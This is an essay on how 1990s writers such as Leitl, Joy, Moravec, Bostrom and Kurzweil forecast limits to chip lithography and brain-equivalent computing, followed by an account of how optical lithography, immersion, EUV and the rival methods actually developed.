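A stronger version appeared a year later, in a November 1996 exchange on the Extropians list (subject line *extropians-digest V1 #110*), where technological optimists discussed topics such as life extension and superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky (1996) started from the claim that computing power doubles every two years. He then supposed that computers eventually match human researchers and take over the work of improving computers. Each doubling would still take two years' worth of research, but the researchers would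 think twice as fast after each one. The doublings would therefore take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so Yudkowsky concluded that computing power would go to infinity that long after computers reached human level.

Later that month, Yudkowsky (1996) quantified this in *Nanotechnology*. He assumed 10^17 ops for the brain, 10^12 ops for computers of the time, and a doubling time of 18 months. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings, which would take until about 2021. The accelerating doublings would then take another three years, so he expected the "Singularity" in about 2025.

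Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, disputed the later steps of the argument, objecting that computing power is not the same as intelligence and asking why the doubling time should shrink as the researchers speed up (Hanson, 1996). Lorrey (1996) defended the starting point, writing that computers of equal cost were still doubling in power every 18 months.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Eugene Leitl (1996) rejected the argument's starting point, writing that computers had already entered a "saturation zone" and that progress came in separate jumps. He expected one jump when massively parallel machines, which split a job among many processors, became common. Chips would then reach the limits of photolithography, and further progress would have to wait for nanotechnology. If the wait began before computers matched human researchers, Yudkowsky's accelerating doublings would never start.

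Leitl's evidence for saturation came partly from his own machines. His old home computer started in about a second and was immediately ready for programming, while his newer Unix machine needed a long list of programs before he could begin work. He also complained that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising, and that designers hid this with tricks that made performance hard to predict.

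The slow start-up is evidence about software more than about chips, and Intel's clock rates were doubling with every generation at the time. The complaint about memory is stronger. Moore told Gibbs that memory had again become much slower than processors, although he thought that small, fast memories close to the processor got around most of the problem. Leitl's doubts reached some of the optimists. When Yudkowsky called the doubling claim the easiest of his arguments to understand, Damien Sullivan (1996) replied that it was also the easiest to doubt, and that Leitl had questioned what "power" meant.

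Nobody in this exchange gave a feature size or speed at which hardware would stall. Leitl's only figure was that a then-current PC could simulate about 100 neurons in real time. At that rate, simulating a brain of 100 billion neurons would take a billion PCs.

### Leitl's numbers

In September 1996, Leitl argued in *Re: The Joys Of Flesh* (1996) that reaching the brain's computing power would take several separate breakthroughs: better chip packaging, a general move to parallel machines, a new chip design for simulating neurons, and finally molecular circuits. He considered it pointless to estimate a date, since nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. He was replying to another subscriber, John Clark, who had argued that even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly change the date of the first artificial intelligence, because computers became a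 thousand times faster every 20 years. Leitl answered that this assumed the trend he disputed.

He also thought that the brain's memory needs ruled out flat semiconductor chips. He worked out the figures in January 1997, in *UPLOAD*, Leitl (1997):

1. The brain has 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, or 10^15 synapses.
2. A simulation updates each synapse 1,000 times per second, at 100 operations per update. That makes 10^20 ops.
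3. Each synapse needs about 50 bits to record its strength, its delay and the neuron it connects to. With some rounding up, the whole brain needs 10^17 bits.
4. The best laboratory memory chips held 10^9 bits, so storing a brain would take 10^8 chips. They would weigh 50 tonnes and use 100 megawatts.
5. Even if photolithography could make structures of 1 nm, which he considered very optimistic, storing a brain would still take 1,000 chips.

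Step 2 makes Leitl's estimate so much higher than the others. Clark had pointed out that neurons seldom fire more than 100 times per second and only a small share fire at any moment. Leitl replied that nobody knew how neurons encode information, so an engineer had to provide for the worst case. If we keep his 100 operations but count one signal per synapse per second, as Carlsmith's upper estimate does, the result falls from 10^20 to 10^17.

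Leitl also had a different goal from Moravec. He wanted to copy a particular person's brain into a computer, and he feared that leaving out synapses would make the copy a different person. "I'd rather remain me," he wrote. Simulating every synapse makes sense for that purpose, but a machine that only has to think as well as a person may need much less computing power. In a March 1997 message, Leitl (1997) also argued that the retina is a special case, so Moravec could not extrapolate from it to the rest of the brain.

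Step 5 is weaker than it sounds, because a thousand chips are too many for a desktop computer but not for a supercomputer. We can also apply his figures to a much coarser process. He assumed 10^14 switches on a 1 nm chip. A 100 nm chip would have 10,000 times fewer, or 10^10, so storing 10^17 bits would take 10 million chips. If each chip weighed half a gram and used one watt, as he assumed, they would weigh 5 tonnes and use 10 megawatts in total. Such a machine would be extremely expensive, but the limits of photolithography wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

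In June 1998, Leitl wrote in *Re: MEDIA* (Leitl, 1998) that a 30 cm wafer made in roughly 0.1 µm technology was "probably the end of the line" for conventional photolithography. He meant a single circuit covering the whole wafer, with hardware that could adapt itself. He did not say how fast it would be, but its speed can be estimated from a new desktop processor mentioned in the same message, AMD's K6-2, with a peak speed of 1.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s. If such a processor takes up 100 mm² in a 0.25 µm process, about 700 of them fit on the wafer, and shrinking to 0.1 µm multiplies their combined speed by 2.5³, or about 16. The wafer would reach about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Matching Moravec's estimate of the brain would take seven such wafers, and matching Leitl's own estimate would take seven million.

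### Waiting for molecules

The length of the stall depended on when molecular manufacturing would arrive. Merkle, its advocate in computing, gave a talk called *Beyond Lithography: Molecular Manufacturing and the Future of Computing* at a 1994 conference on high-speed computing. Both he and Leitl looked beyond lithography to molecules, but Merkle treated molecular manufacturing as the industry's next stage, while Leitl stressed that nobody had shown it could work.

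Montemerlo and colleagues estimated that computers with parts a few nanometres across could pack in up to 10,000 times as many components as the smallest microcomputers of 1996, and could also be orders of magnitude faster. Some designs relied on the quantum effects that stop ordinary transistors from working at that size.

Clark held that no law of physics forbids machines that assemble objects atom by atom, so the only obstacles were in engineering. Leitl thought the line between physics and engineering was less clear. Such a machine has to remove an atom from a surface and replace it with a reactive one before a stray atom takes its place. It also has to build copies of itself, because a single machine is far too slow to make anything useful. If each copy is slightly less accurate than the last, the process soon breaks down. Leitl argued that without a working example or very good simulations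 and experiments, nobody could know that all the steps would work together.

Still, Leitl thought people could probably solve the problem by combining biochemistry, chemical synthesis and microscopes that move single atoms. He was more optimistic about simpler molecular circuits that assemble themselves, which don't need machines that copy themselves. He therefore saw the limit as temporary, but he gave no date for its end.

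Leitl's expectation of a stall softened over the next few years. In February 2000, Leitl (2000), in *near-term processing power growth*, predicted that growth would "stall briefly" once designers had merged processors and memory on one chip. Circuits covering whole wafers would then allow some more growth, and he expected molecular circuits, probably built on top of ordinary silicon, to be available by the time chipmakers needed them. By May 2004 he was defending Moore's law. Neal (2004), in *diffraction limit*, quotes him as expecting it to hold until at least 2012 because demand would keep pushing chipmakers to shrink features.

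### Bill Joy's date

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had helped design three families of processors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that until the previous year he had expected Moore's law to last only until about 2010, when chips would begin to reach physical limits. He had not thought it obvious that a new technology would arrive in time.

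Joy changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace printed transistors, had become practical. Joy now expected another 30 years of progress at the rate of Moore's law or faster. He wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he considered enough for human-level computing.

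On Joy's earlier view, computing power would have kept doubling every 18 months only until about 2010. Ten years at that rate is 6.7 doublings, or a factor of about 100, which would have left personal computers 10,000 times short of his target in 2010. A factor of a million takes 20 doublings, or 30 years, so his date of 2030 matches Moore's law continued from 2000.

The conclusion depends on when progress stops, but Joy gave no feature size or calculation to support his date. He called a millionfold increase sufficient but did not claim that it was necessary. He did not make the ceiling argument himself before 1999. Intelligent machines had always seemed very far off to him, mostly because software was so fragile, and he began to take human-level hardware seriously only after he had abandoned the 2010 limit.

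Joy still believed that printed chips would reach their limits, but he became confident that something else would be ready. Mark Reed, a Yale engineer whom Joy credits with teaching him about molecular electronics, was more cautious. In *The Promise of Molecular Computing*, Reed (2000) agreed that chips made by lithography were quickly approaching their limits but considered it an open question whether the alternatives would be viable.

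### The ceiling in numbers

None of these writers calculated the number of operations that a given feature size would allow. The following calculation illustrates how they might have done it. It starts with the fastest computer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and assumes that its chips had 0.35 µm features. It also assumes that the number of chips stays the same and that each chip gains the full s³ of Dennard scaling until features reach the limit. For a limit of 0.13 µm, s is 0.35/0.13 = 2.69, and s³ is 19.5.

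| Smallest feature | Whose forecast | Gain | Supercomputer, in ops | Compared with 10^14 ops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 µm | Donald, upper figure | × 1.6 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 42 times short |
| 0.18 µm | Moore, 1995 | × 7.4 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 9 times short |
| 0.15 µm | Donald, lower figure | × 12.7 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 5 times short |
| 0.13 µm | Moore, about 1997, for optics | × 19.5 | 2.9 × 10^13 | 3.4 times short |
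| 0.1 µm | Leitl, 1998 | × 43 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 1.6 times short |
| 0.042 µm | Moore, September 1997, five more generations | × 580 | 8.7 × 10^14 | 8.7 times above |

With every limit from 0.3 to 0.1 µm, the supercomputer stays below the low estimate of the brain's computing power. But this implies a stall only if nobody builds a larger computer, since a machine that falls short by a factor of 3.4 could reach the estimate with 3.4 times as many chips. At the price per chip of the $94 million machine that Bostrom mentioned, 10^14 ops would cost about $160 million once chips had become 19.5 times as powerful.

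At 0.13 µm, the machine falls short of 10^17 ops, the high estimate of the brain's computing power, by a factor of 3,400, and closing that gap would cost about $160 billion. The conclusion that chips would stall below the brain depends on that estimate. It would hold even if the estimated limit of optics were far off, because Moore's five further generations would still leave the machine short by a factor of 115.

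The argument is strongest for a cheap computer. A desktop machine of 100 MIPS, a reasonable figure for the mid-1990s, would reach about 2,000 MIPS with 0.13 µm features, which is 50,000 times less than Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Gaining the full factor of a million by shrinking alone would require features 100 times smaller, or 3.5 nm, which is only about 15 times the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. The conclusion depends on requiring the machine to be cheap and on assuming that only shrinking makes computing cheaper. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all expected computers to keep improving past such limits.

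If transistors really stopped working below 0.1 µm, replacing optical lithography would not have changed these results much, because going from 0.13 to 0.1 µm would have raised them by only a factor of 2.2. The 10,000-fold increase in density that Montemerlo and colleagues hoped for would have taken the supercomputer to 1.5 × 10^16 ops even with no gain in switching speed. The desktop computer would have reached a million MIPS, so the molecular parts would also have had to switch 100 times faster than the transistors of the time to reach Moravec's figure.

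## How did those who expected hardware to reach the brain answer?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all accepted that the existing way of making chips would reach its limit. Moravec expected it to last about another decade, Bostrom put the limit at about 2007, and Kurzweil put it no later than 2019. Unlike Leitl, they did not expect computers to stop improving at that point.

### Moravec: engineers had said this before

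According to Moravec, chips in the mid-1970s held about ten thousand components, and their finest details were approaching 3 µm. Experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that miniaturization would soon end. They said that 3 µm was barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed the chips, and that so few impurity atoms defined each component that chance variation would soon spoil most components. They also warned that strong electric fields were making atoms creep through the crystal, that radiation was erasing memory cells, and that chips would soon produce more heat than anyone could remove.

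Chipmakers solved these problems, and progress sped up. They switched to shorter-wavelength light, placed the impurities more precisely, lowered the voltage and found better insulators, heat sinks and packaging. Moravec thinks the engineers didn't foresee this because they were busy perfecting the established process. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies invested heavily in them once the need became urgent.

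Moravec saw the same thing happening in 1996, when major newspapers and scientific magazines worried that progress might end within a decade. The cost of a new plant was approaching a billion dollars. Chip features were shrinking toward 0.1 µm, where electrons would tunnel out of the transistors, and the wiring was getting so dense that it would crowd out components and slow signals down. Moravec replied that cheaper plants could make the same chips, though fewer of them and at a higher price per chip. Companies built giant plants because they were competing on price. His reply addresses the fear that nobody could afford to make the chips at all, but it is less reassuring about whether computers that use them would be cheap.

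Moravec cites none of the articles from the 1970s, although Moore's admission that the industry had once given up on light at 1 µm fits his account. His treatment of the optics is also imprecise. Light had much more room for improvement in the 1970s than in 1996. The early projection machines used 436 nm light, so a 3 µm line was about seven wavelengths wide, and even a lens with an NA of 0.28 could in theory have printed lines of 0.39 µm, nearly eight times finer. By 1996 the best chips had features of about 0.35 µm, and a 365 nm machine with an NA of 0.60 could in theory reach 0.15 µm, only 2.3 times finer. Some of the old solutions also had limits, such as lowering the voltage, which leakage eventually prevents.

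The precedent shows that an engineer's warning is weak evidence of a real limit, because engineers gave similar warnings when no limit was near. But it can't rule out a limit, since false alarms would probably precede a real one too. The argument therefore depends on what technologies laboratories were developing in 1998.

Moravec's main candidates were single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which switch by the interference of electron waves. These devices work better as they shrink, whereas ordinary transistors get worse when electrons behave like waves. At the feature sizes of the 1990s, a little heat disrupted them, so researchers had demonstrated them mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero. At about 0.01 µm, they would work at room temperature. Moravec expected more than a thousand times the density of existing chips and possibly a thousand times the speed. The density estimate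 matches the shrink from 0.35 µm to 0.01 µm, which would fit about 1,200 (35²) times as many devices in the same area.

These devices would address the concern that transistors would stop working below 0.1 µm, but not Donald's worry about light, because manufacturers would still need a way to make 0.01 µm features. Moravec wrote only that "advanced descendants" of existing machinery could make them.

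### Bostrom: more computing from the same features

Bostrom conceded more than Moravec did. He accepted the limit in 2007 and also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. After that, forecasters would have to look directly at what is physically possible, which shows what people could build if they wanted to, but not when they would build it.

He noted that computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he listed ways it could keep advancing. The table sorts them by whether they make chip features smaller.

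| Proposal | Smaller features? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-shift masks | Yes, to 0.13 µm | Denser, faster chips, still printed with ordinary ultraviolet light |
| EUV or x-rays | Yes | Finer printing than phase-shift masks allow |
| Electron beams | Yes | Finer gates where speed matters most |
| Gallium arsenide and other materials | Indirectly | Transistors that still work at smaller sizes |
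| Quantum transistors | Not necessarily | Faster switching or lower energy use |
| More layers | No | More circuitry on the same area |
| Bigger wafers | No | More chips per wafer, or much bigger chips if they tolerate defects |
| Stacked chips (added in 1998) | No | More connections between neighbouring chips |
| Many processors in parallel | No | A bigger computer |

Phase-shift masks would have shrunk chip features about as far as Moore then expected light could. The possible successors, EUV, x-rays and electron beams, were not yet practical, so citing them could not persuade someone who doubted that a successor would arrive on time. The proposals that don't rely on smaller features are a better reply, because they contradict the claim that line width determines how much computing a machine can do.

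Some of the improvements Bostrom cites add less computing power than he suggests. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, but each chip on it is no more powerful unless designers make the chips bigger. Bigger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so Bostrom proposed hardware that can adapt to its own errors. Leitl hoped for much the same in his wafer-sized circuit.

Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the low brain estimate, 10^14 ops, between 2004 and 2008, at about the time when silicon would reach its limit. He expected them to reach the high estimate in about 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months, or 2024 if it doubled every 18. (These dates fit his unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17 ops. For 10^17 they would be one or two years earlier.) Both dates fall after 2012, when he thought Moore's law would no longer be a good guide, so his case for the high estimate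 rests on the technologies in the list.

### From density to dollars

Bostrom also preferred to measure Moore's law by computing power per dollar rather than by density. He had already included this measure in a note in the first version of his paper, dated 10 December (Bostrom 1997), along with nearly the same list of technologies, so he didn't adopt it later to rescue a failing forecast. In that version he claimed that density and speed had grown at the same rate, but in the revision he said only that they had been highly correlated.

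In a postscript of August 2000, Bostrom gave a more practical reason. IBM was planning Blue Gene, a computer of more than 10^15 ops, for about 2005, and it would get most of its power from using many processors instead of faster ones. He argued that estimates of when machines could match the brain should consider how much computing $100 million buys. The government had earlier ordered 3 × 10^12 ops for $94 million, and by October 1998 it had ordered 10^13 ops for $85 million, or 3.7 times as much per dollar.

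Computing power per dollar is a sensible measure for the brain question, but it makes Bostrom's proposal to use parallel processors look weaker. Doubling the number of processors roughly doubles the price, so parallel machines don't by themselves make computing cheaper. Builders can make a one-time saving by replacing a few expensive chips with many cheap, moderately fast ones. After that, the price of computing falls only if chips keep getting cheaper, and finer printing had been one of the main reasons they did. Bostrom says that computing per dollar had historically kept pace with density, but that doesn't show what happens to the price when density stops rising.

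### Kurzweil: each technology gives way to another

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected features to be "just a few atoms in width" by 2019, when finer photolithography would bring no further gains. That date is a little early by his own figures. He says technology shrinks by a factor of 5.6 per decade, which would reduce the 0.25 µm lines of 1998 to about 7 nm in 2019, or the width of nearly 30 silicon atoms.

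Kurzweil thought computing would continue to advance on a different technological basis. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 well-known machines, beginning with the calculators of the 1890 US census. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil describes each technology as following an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, but the combined line kept rising. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years before 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

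His favourite example is the vacuum tube. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he describes how engineers shrank tubes until they could not make them any smaller and keep the vacuum, and transistors then took over. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. He estimated that a one-inch cube of nanotube circuits would be a million times as powerful as a brain.

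Kurzweil fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 10^-5 for 1900 and 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000. Its value reaches 2 × 10^16, his figure for the brain, between 2023 and 2024. The next table starts from the formula's value for 2000 and changes only the growth after that year.

| Growth after 2000 | When $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 per second |
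|---|---|
| Kurzweil's accelerating curve | 2023 to 2024 |
| Doubling every 14.5 months, the curve's rate in 2000 | 2028 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 2034 |
| Doubling every three years | 2069 |

The acceleration that Kurzweil stresses saves only about four years. The doubling time matters far more, and it was also disputed. Tweney reports in *Does Moore's Law still hold true?* that Ilkka Tuomi, a visiting scholar at a European Commission research centre, found that none of the common versions of Moore's law fits the data. Discussing Tuomi's work, the economist Arnold Kling said the doubling time may be closer to three years and noted how much this matters for forecasts like Kurzweil's.

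Kurzweil explains the acceleration with a simple model. Computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and better computers help people gain that knowledge faster. This gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers, e^(gt), also grows exponentially, knowledge W follows

dW/dt = k × e^(gt) × W

and the solution is a double exponential, W = C × exp((k/g) × e^(gt)). (The solution that Kurzweil prints has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly than the double exponential that he claims.) The model has no term for physical limits. It assumes that new knowledge will always improve computers as much as it did before, which is what the pessimists denied.

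Kurzweil's chart is better evidence because it shows that computing got cheaper for half a century before anyone printed a chip, so the trend doesn't depend on lithography. His choice of famous machines probably favours successful ones, but Moravec had made a similar chart with 150 computers. Kurzweil (2007) later presented the trend as the same progression in different machines.

However, Kurzweil's chart contains only four changes of technology and is too coarse to rule out short delays. Its fitted curve rises by more than fourteen powers of ten from 1900 to 2000, while a five-year pause in the 1950s would have caused a shortfall of less than one power of ten. Donald meant a delay of about that length by "a major hesitation", so the chart is better evidence against a stall of several decades than against the delay Donald described.

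Engineers also can't learn from a trend line what to build next. In Kirkus Reviews, the reviewer of Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* objected that the forecast needs "a certain faith in as yet unforeseeable technical breakthroughs." Kurzweil offered a mechanism in an interview about four years after the book, arguing that when people see the end of one technology coming, they work harder on the next. Denning and Lewis (2017) give a similar explanation, in which companies move to a new technology when the old one brings diminishing returns.

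The vacuum tube example only partly supports this. By Kurzweil's own dates, engineers had the transistor in about 1947, and tube computers were still new in 1952, when one was used to predict an election. The transistor therefore existed years before anyone urgently needed a replacement for tubes. Pressure can speed up the development of a device that already works in a laboratory, but it's less clear that pressure can produce a new one by a deadline.

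Cheaper computing also doesn't guarantee proportional progress in what computers can do. A post by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, shows that chess programs' ratings rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially.

### Where the two sides parted

Much of the dispute was about whether a large parallel machine counts. Leitl had treated the general move to such machines as a breakthrough still to come. Sandberg thought individual processors could not keep getting more powerful in the long run, so intelligence would have to turn to parallel systems. He gave the brain as an example of slow parts that work well together. The idea had reached the newspapers by July 2000, when *A Break in Moore's Law, But, Hey, Who's Counting?* (Lohr, 2000) connected IBM's newest supercomputer with the fear that chips were near their limits.

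Some of the best evidence for Leitl's caution comes from Moravec. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, mentioned that AI researchers seemed to have had a parallel computer, the Connection Machine, before 1990. Moravec replied that he had tried to run a robot's mapping program on one with 4,096 processors in 1992. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He had better results running learning programs on a few dozen ordinary workstations. So a program that can be split into many parts can still run badly on many chips if the parts have to exchange data constantly. Nobody knew whether a brain-like program would have this problem.

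Moravec wrote that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, but he saw no reason to spend $20 million on imitating one person when millions of people were available. He thought a machine that could do this would make economic sense at about $1,000. David Villa, a reader, answered in the commentary that proving it possible was worth the money, and that a slightly larger machine might surpass people and lead to cheap "super-minds". Moravec replied that a serious attempt would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people believed in it.

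Moravec preferred to wait for computing prices to fall, and used a small model to explain why. It assumes that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS. It also assumes that the price of computing halves every year and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With one workstation each, 1,000 researchers get enough computing power in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten of them and gives each a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, they get it six years sooner, in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then.

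Waiting is sensible only if the price of computing keeps falling. If it halved ten times and then stopped because of a limit on photolithography, the workstation would stay at about 100,000 MIPS, and a machine that matches the brain would cost about $100 million a year from then on. *Physical Limits of Computing* describes a feedback loop in which cheaper computing creates new uses, and demand from those uses pays for further improvement. A stall in prices would weaken that loop just when builders needed more money. The industry was spending $20 to $30 billion a year on chip research, and Bostrom expected this funding to level out sooner or later, which could also slow progress.

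The two sides also disagreed about how much the size of the estimate of the brain's computing power matters. In the commentary, Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the useful result of a computation is what matters, however many signals the brain uses to reach it. The optimists thought a higher estimate would only slightly delay the date when hardware matches the brain. Bostrom put the delay at three to five years for a tenfold increase in his upper estimate, and Kurzweil thought even much higher estimates would add relatively few years. The delays are this short only if computing power keeps doubling, so the estimate matters far more to someone who expects a stall.

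The remaining question was whether a successor technology would arrive on time. Kurzweil thought three-dimensional molecular computing would come "in plenty of time", and by late 2007 he expected a nanotube circuit to be on the market the following year. In a 1997 exchange on the Extropians list, one subscriber was confident that computers as powerful as the brain were possible, since nature had already made brains, but he would not have been surprised if chips got stuck after one or two more generations, leaving the fastest Pentium at 500 MHz for decades. Another subscriber saw no reason why other technologies would not overtake it.

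Moravec's forecast could have held even if a successor to existing chipmaking techniques had arrived years late. He expected existing techniques to produce chips of over 100,000 MIPS within a decade, and home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. The remaining thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. At the rate of one a year that he saw in the late 1990s, they would take from about 2008 to 2018, leaving roughly twelve years for delays.

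## Did chipmakers need a new manufacturing process after all?

Chipmakers did need a new kind of light, but about twenty years later than pessimists in the 1990s expected, and only for much finer lines. Until about 2018, they printed every commercial processor with ultraviolet light and lenses, as they had in 1995. Since then, the leading manufacturers have used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for their finest layers and the older method for most others.

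### How far ultraviolet light went

The table shows how leading chipmakers printed the finest layers of each node. The half-pitches are for the finest wires on Intel's chips down to the 14 nm node and on TSMC's chips at 7 nm.

| Start of production | Node | Light for the finest layers | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 180 nm | 248 nm | 250 nm |
| 2001 | 130 nm | 248 nm | 175 nm |
| 2003 | 90 nm | 193 nm | 110 nm |
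| 2005 | 65 nm | 193 nm | 105 nm |
| 2007 | 45 nm | 193 nm | 80 nm |
| 2009 | 32 nm | 193 nm with water | 56 nm |
| 2011 | 22 nm | 193 nm with water | 40 nm |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 193 nm with water, double patterning | 26 nm |
| 2018 | 7 nm | 193 nm with water, multiple patterning | 20 nm |

Chipmakers used each kind of light for longer than they had planned because the machines already worked. Around 2002, they still made the newest microprocessors with 248 nm light, although the chips' smallest features measured about 95 nm. Bob Sell of the glass company Corning told Hogan that five or six years earlier, nobody had thought 248 nm light would work for that generation.

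After 193 nm light, the industry planned to move to 157 nm. Tony Yen of Sematech expected the most advanced factories to use it by the end of 2005. Ordinary lens glass absorbs light at 157 nm, so the lenses had to be calcium fluoride, and suppliers struggled to grow large crystals of high enough quality. Intel dropped 157 nm from its plans in 2003. Brueck (2004) reported in *Optical litho* that development was on hold because of the lens materials, and that the industry had enthusiastically taken up water immersion instead.

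Immersion gave finer lines than 157 nm light and required fewer changes, because chipmakers could keep using 193 nm lasers and much the same masks and resists. The water caused problems, such as currents and eddies that distort the image. But J. Tracy Weed of the software company Numerical Technologies thought these would be easier to handle than an EUV mask, which has to be accurate to the atom.

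Intel's 22 nm node reached a half-pitch of 40 nm in 2011, close to the limit for a single exposure through water. Chipmakers then turned to multiple patterning. On the first "7 nm" chips, some layers took several exposures or two rounds of spacers. These chips' half-pitch of 20 nm corresponds to a k1 of 0.14, well below the minimum of 0.25 for a single exposure.

Brueck had estimated that printing a layer in two interleaved halves would cost two or three times as much as a single exposure. Chipmakers paid this higher cost only for their finest layers, whereas a new wavelength required new lasers, optics and resists before anyone could sell a chip made with it. Yablonovitch told Hogan that a source with half the wavelength is "going to cost a lot more than twice as much."

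A successor also had to be fast. One that printed finer lines at a tenth of the speed would have made each chip far more expensive. *FAB Expectations*, a 2008 article in the magazine of the optics society SPIE, reported that lithography machines could process more than 100 wafers an hour. Since 1965, resolution had improved nearly a thousandfold, and the number of image points a machine could print per second had grown a millionfold.

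### Forecasts that light would fail

Lithographers joke that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. SPIE traces the joke to a 1997 handbook chapter by Harry Levinson and William Arnold. It says people had been predicting the end since the late 1970s or earlier, when features measured about 1 µm. According to Brueck, the usual forecast was that optical lithography would end within two chip generations.

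Hand (1998) made a typical forecast in *Photonics Will Assist Next Lithography Tool*. He noted that optical lithography had survived predictions of its end year after year, but wrote that it was certainly reaching its limits and would last for one or two more generations. Levenson (1993) was more hopeful in *Wavefront Engineering for Photolithography*, but he also asked whether light could print 250 nm or 100 nm features.

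| Expected limit | Who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 µm | Sceptics from the late 1970s | By 1993, memory chips with millions of smaller features cost as little as $5 |
| 0.5 µm | Early supporters of x-rays, as Moore recalled | Light printed 0.5 µm features in full production by 1993 |
| 0.18 to 0.13 µm | Moore in the mid-1990s, Hand in 1998 | 248 nm light served for both nodes, and 193 nm light went further |
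| 0.1 µm | Leitl in 1998 | 193 nm light printed wires with a half-pitch of 80 nm in 2007, without water |

Forecasters often treated the current lens and process as fixed. Levenson gave the resolution limit as 0.6 × λ/NA. With the lenses of 1993, which had an NA of 0.5, that came to 440 nm for 365 nm light. Machines using the same light later printed 280 nm features because designers improved the lenses and lowered k1, the factor of 0.6 in Levenson's formula. Levenson knew well that such improvements were possible. He had helped to invent the phase-shift mask, and he reported that Hitachi had already used such masks and 365 nm light to print 250 nm lines on a prototype 256-megabit memory chip, the generation that supposedly needed x-rays.

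The people developing successors made the opposite mistake and expected them too soon. Around 2002 Sematech was aiming for the first use of EUV in 2007, and Yen said it might slip to 2008 or 2009, but it took another decade beyond that. The two errors are connected, since every extension of ordinary light gave chipmakers a reason to put off buying EUV machines, which were expensive and unfinished.

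The forecasters were right that a limit existed, since no factory prints a half-pitch below 36 nm in a single exposure of 193 nm light through water. But they put the limit too high, and most did not consider that chipmakers could get below it with a second exposure.

### What became of the rivals

By 1993, companies and governments had spent twenty years and hundreds of millions of dollars on x-ray, electron and ion lithography. Levenson concluded that none had proved economically viable.

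X-rays from a synchrotron were the furthest along. Their supporters hoped to use them for 256-megabit memory chips in 1996, so they had about a year to prove that the new masks, resists and alignment systems were reliable. They missed that deadline, and chipmakers printed those chips with light instead. The x-ray mask remained the main difficulty, as Moore had warned. A synchrotron also makes sense only if it supplies many lithography machines at once, so a chipmaker could not try the method on one layer before expanding its use. IBM, which had built its own synchrotron in New York State, gave up on x-ray lithography around the end of the decade.

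Electron projection was supposed to be faster than drawing a pattern line by line. In a system from Bell Labs, a wide electron beam passed through a mask made of a thin membrane with a heavy-metal pattern on it. The metal scattered electrons, an aperture blocked the scattered ones, and the rest formed an image on the wafer. A stronger beam printed faster but blurred the image, because electrons repel one another.

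Ion lithography also had a problem with the mask. Ions do not pass through a solid membrane, so the pattern has to be made of holes. The middle of a ring-shaped hole would have nothing to hold it up, so such shapes had to be split between two masks.

Electron beams did prove useful for making masks. A mask can be used for thousands of wafers, so a machine can spend hours writing it. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication, which had worked on ion projection, developed a mask writer with 262,144 electron beams, and mask makers now use such machines to write masks for EUV. Writing directly on wafers has been much less successful. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography spent more than fifteen years developing a machine with thousands of beams and went bankrupt in 2018.

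Stamping was little known but had good resolution. Around 2002, a team at the University of Texas was reliably printing features below 60 nm by pressing a quartz mould into a liquid resist and hardening the resist with ultraviolet light. Yen objected that the mould's pattern has to be the same size as the finished one, whereas a lens shrinks the pattern of an ordinary mask. A mould also touches the wafer, so a stray particle can damage both.

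Hand thought the industry could afford to support only one successor. Sematech and its members chose EUV, and the money followed.

### The molecules that changed Bill Joy's mind

Joy gave up his 2010 limit in 1999 because he had heard that molecular electronics had become practical. That year, groups at Hewlett-Packard and the University of California, Los Angeles, reported switches made from layers of molecules between crossing wires.

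The field then had a bad decade. In 2002 an investigating committee found that Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs had fabricated data, including results on transistors made from single molecules. In some genuine devices, researchers traced the switching to changes in the metal contacts rather than to the molecules. The most impressive result came in 2007, when a California team built a 160,000-bit memory with far denser wiring than any commercial chip of the time, but many of its bits did not work and the switches wore out after a few uses.

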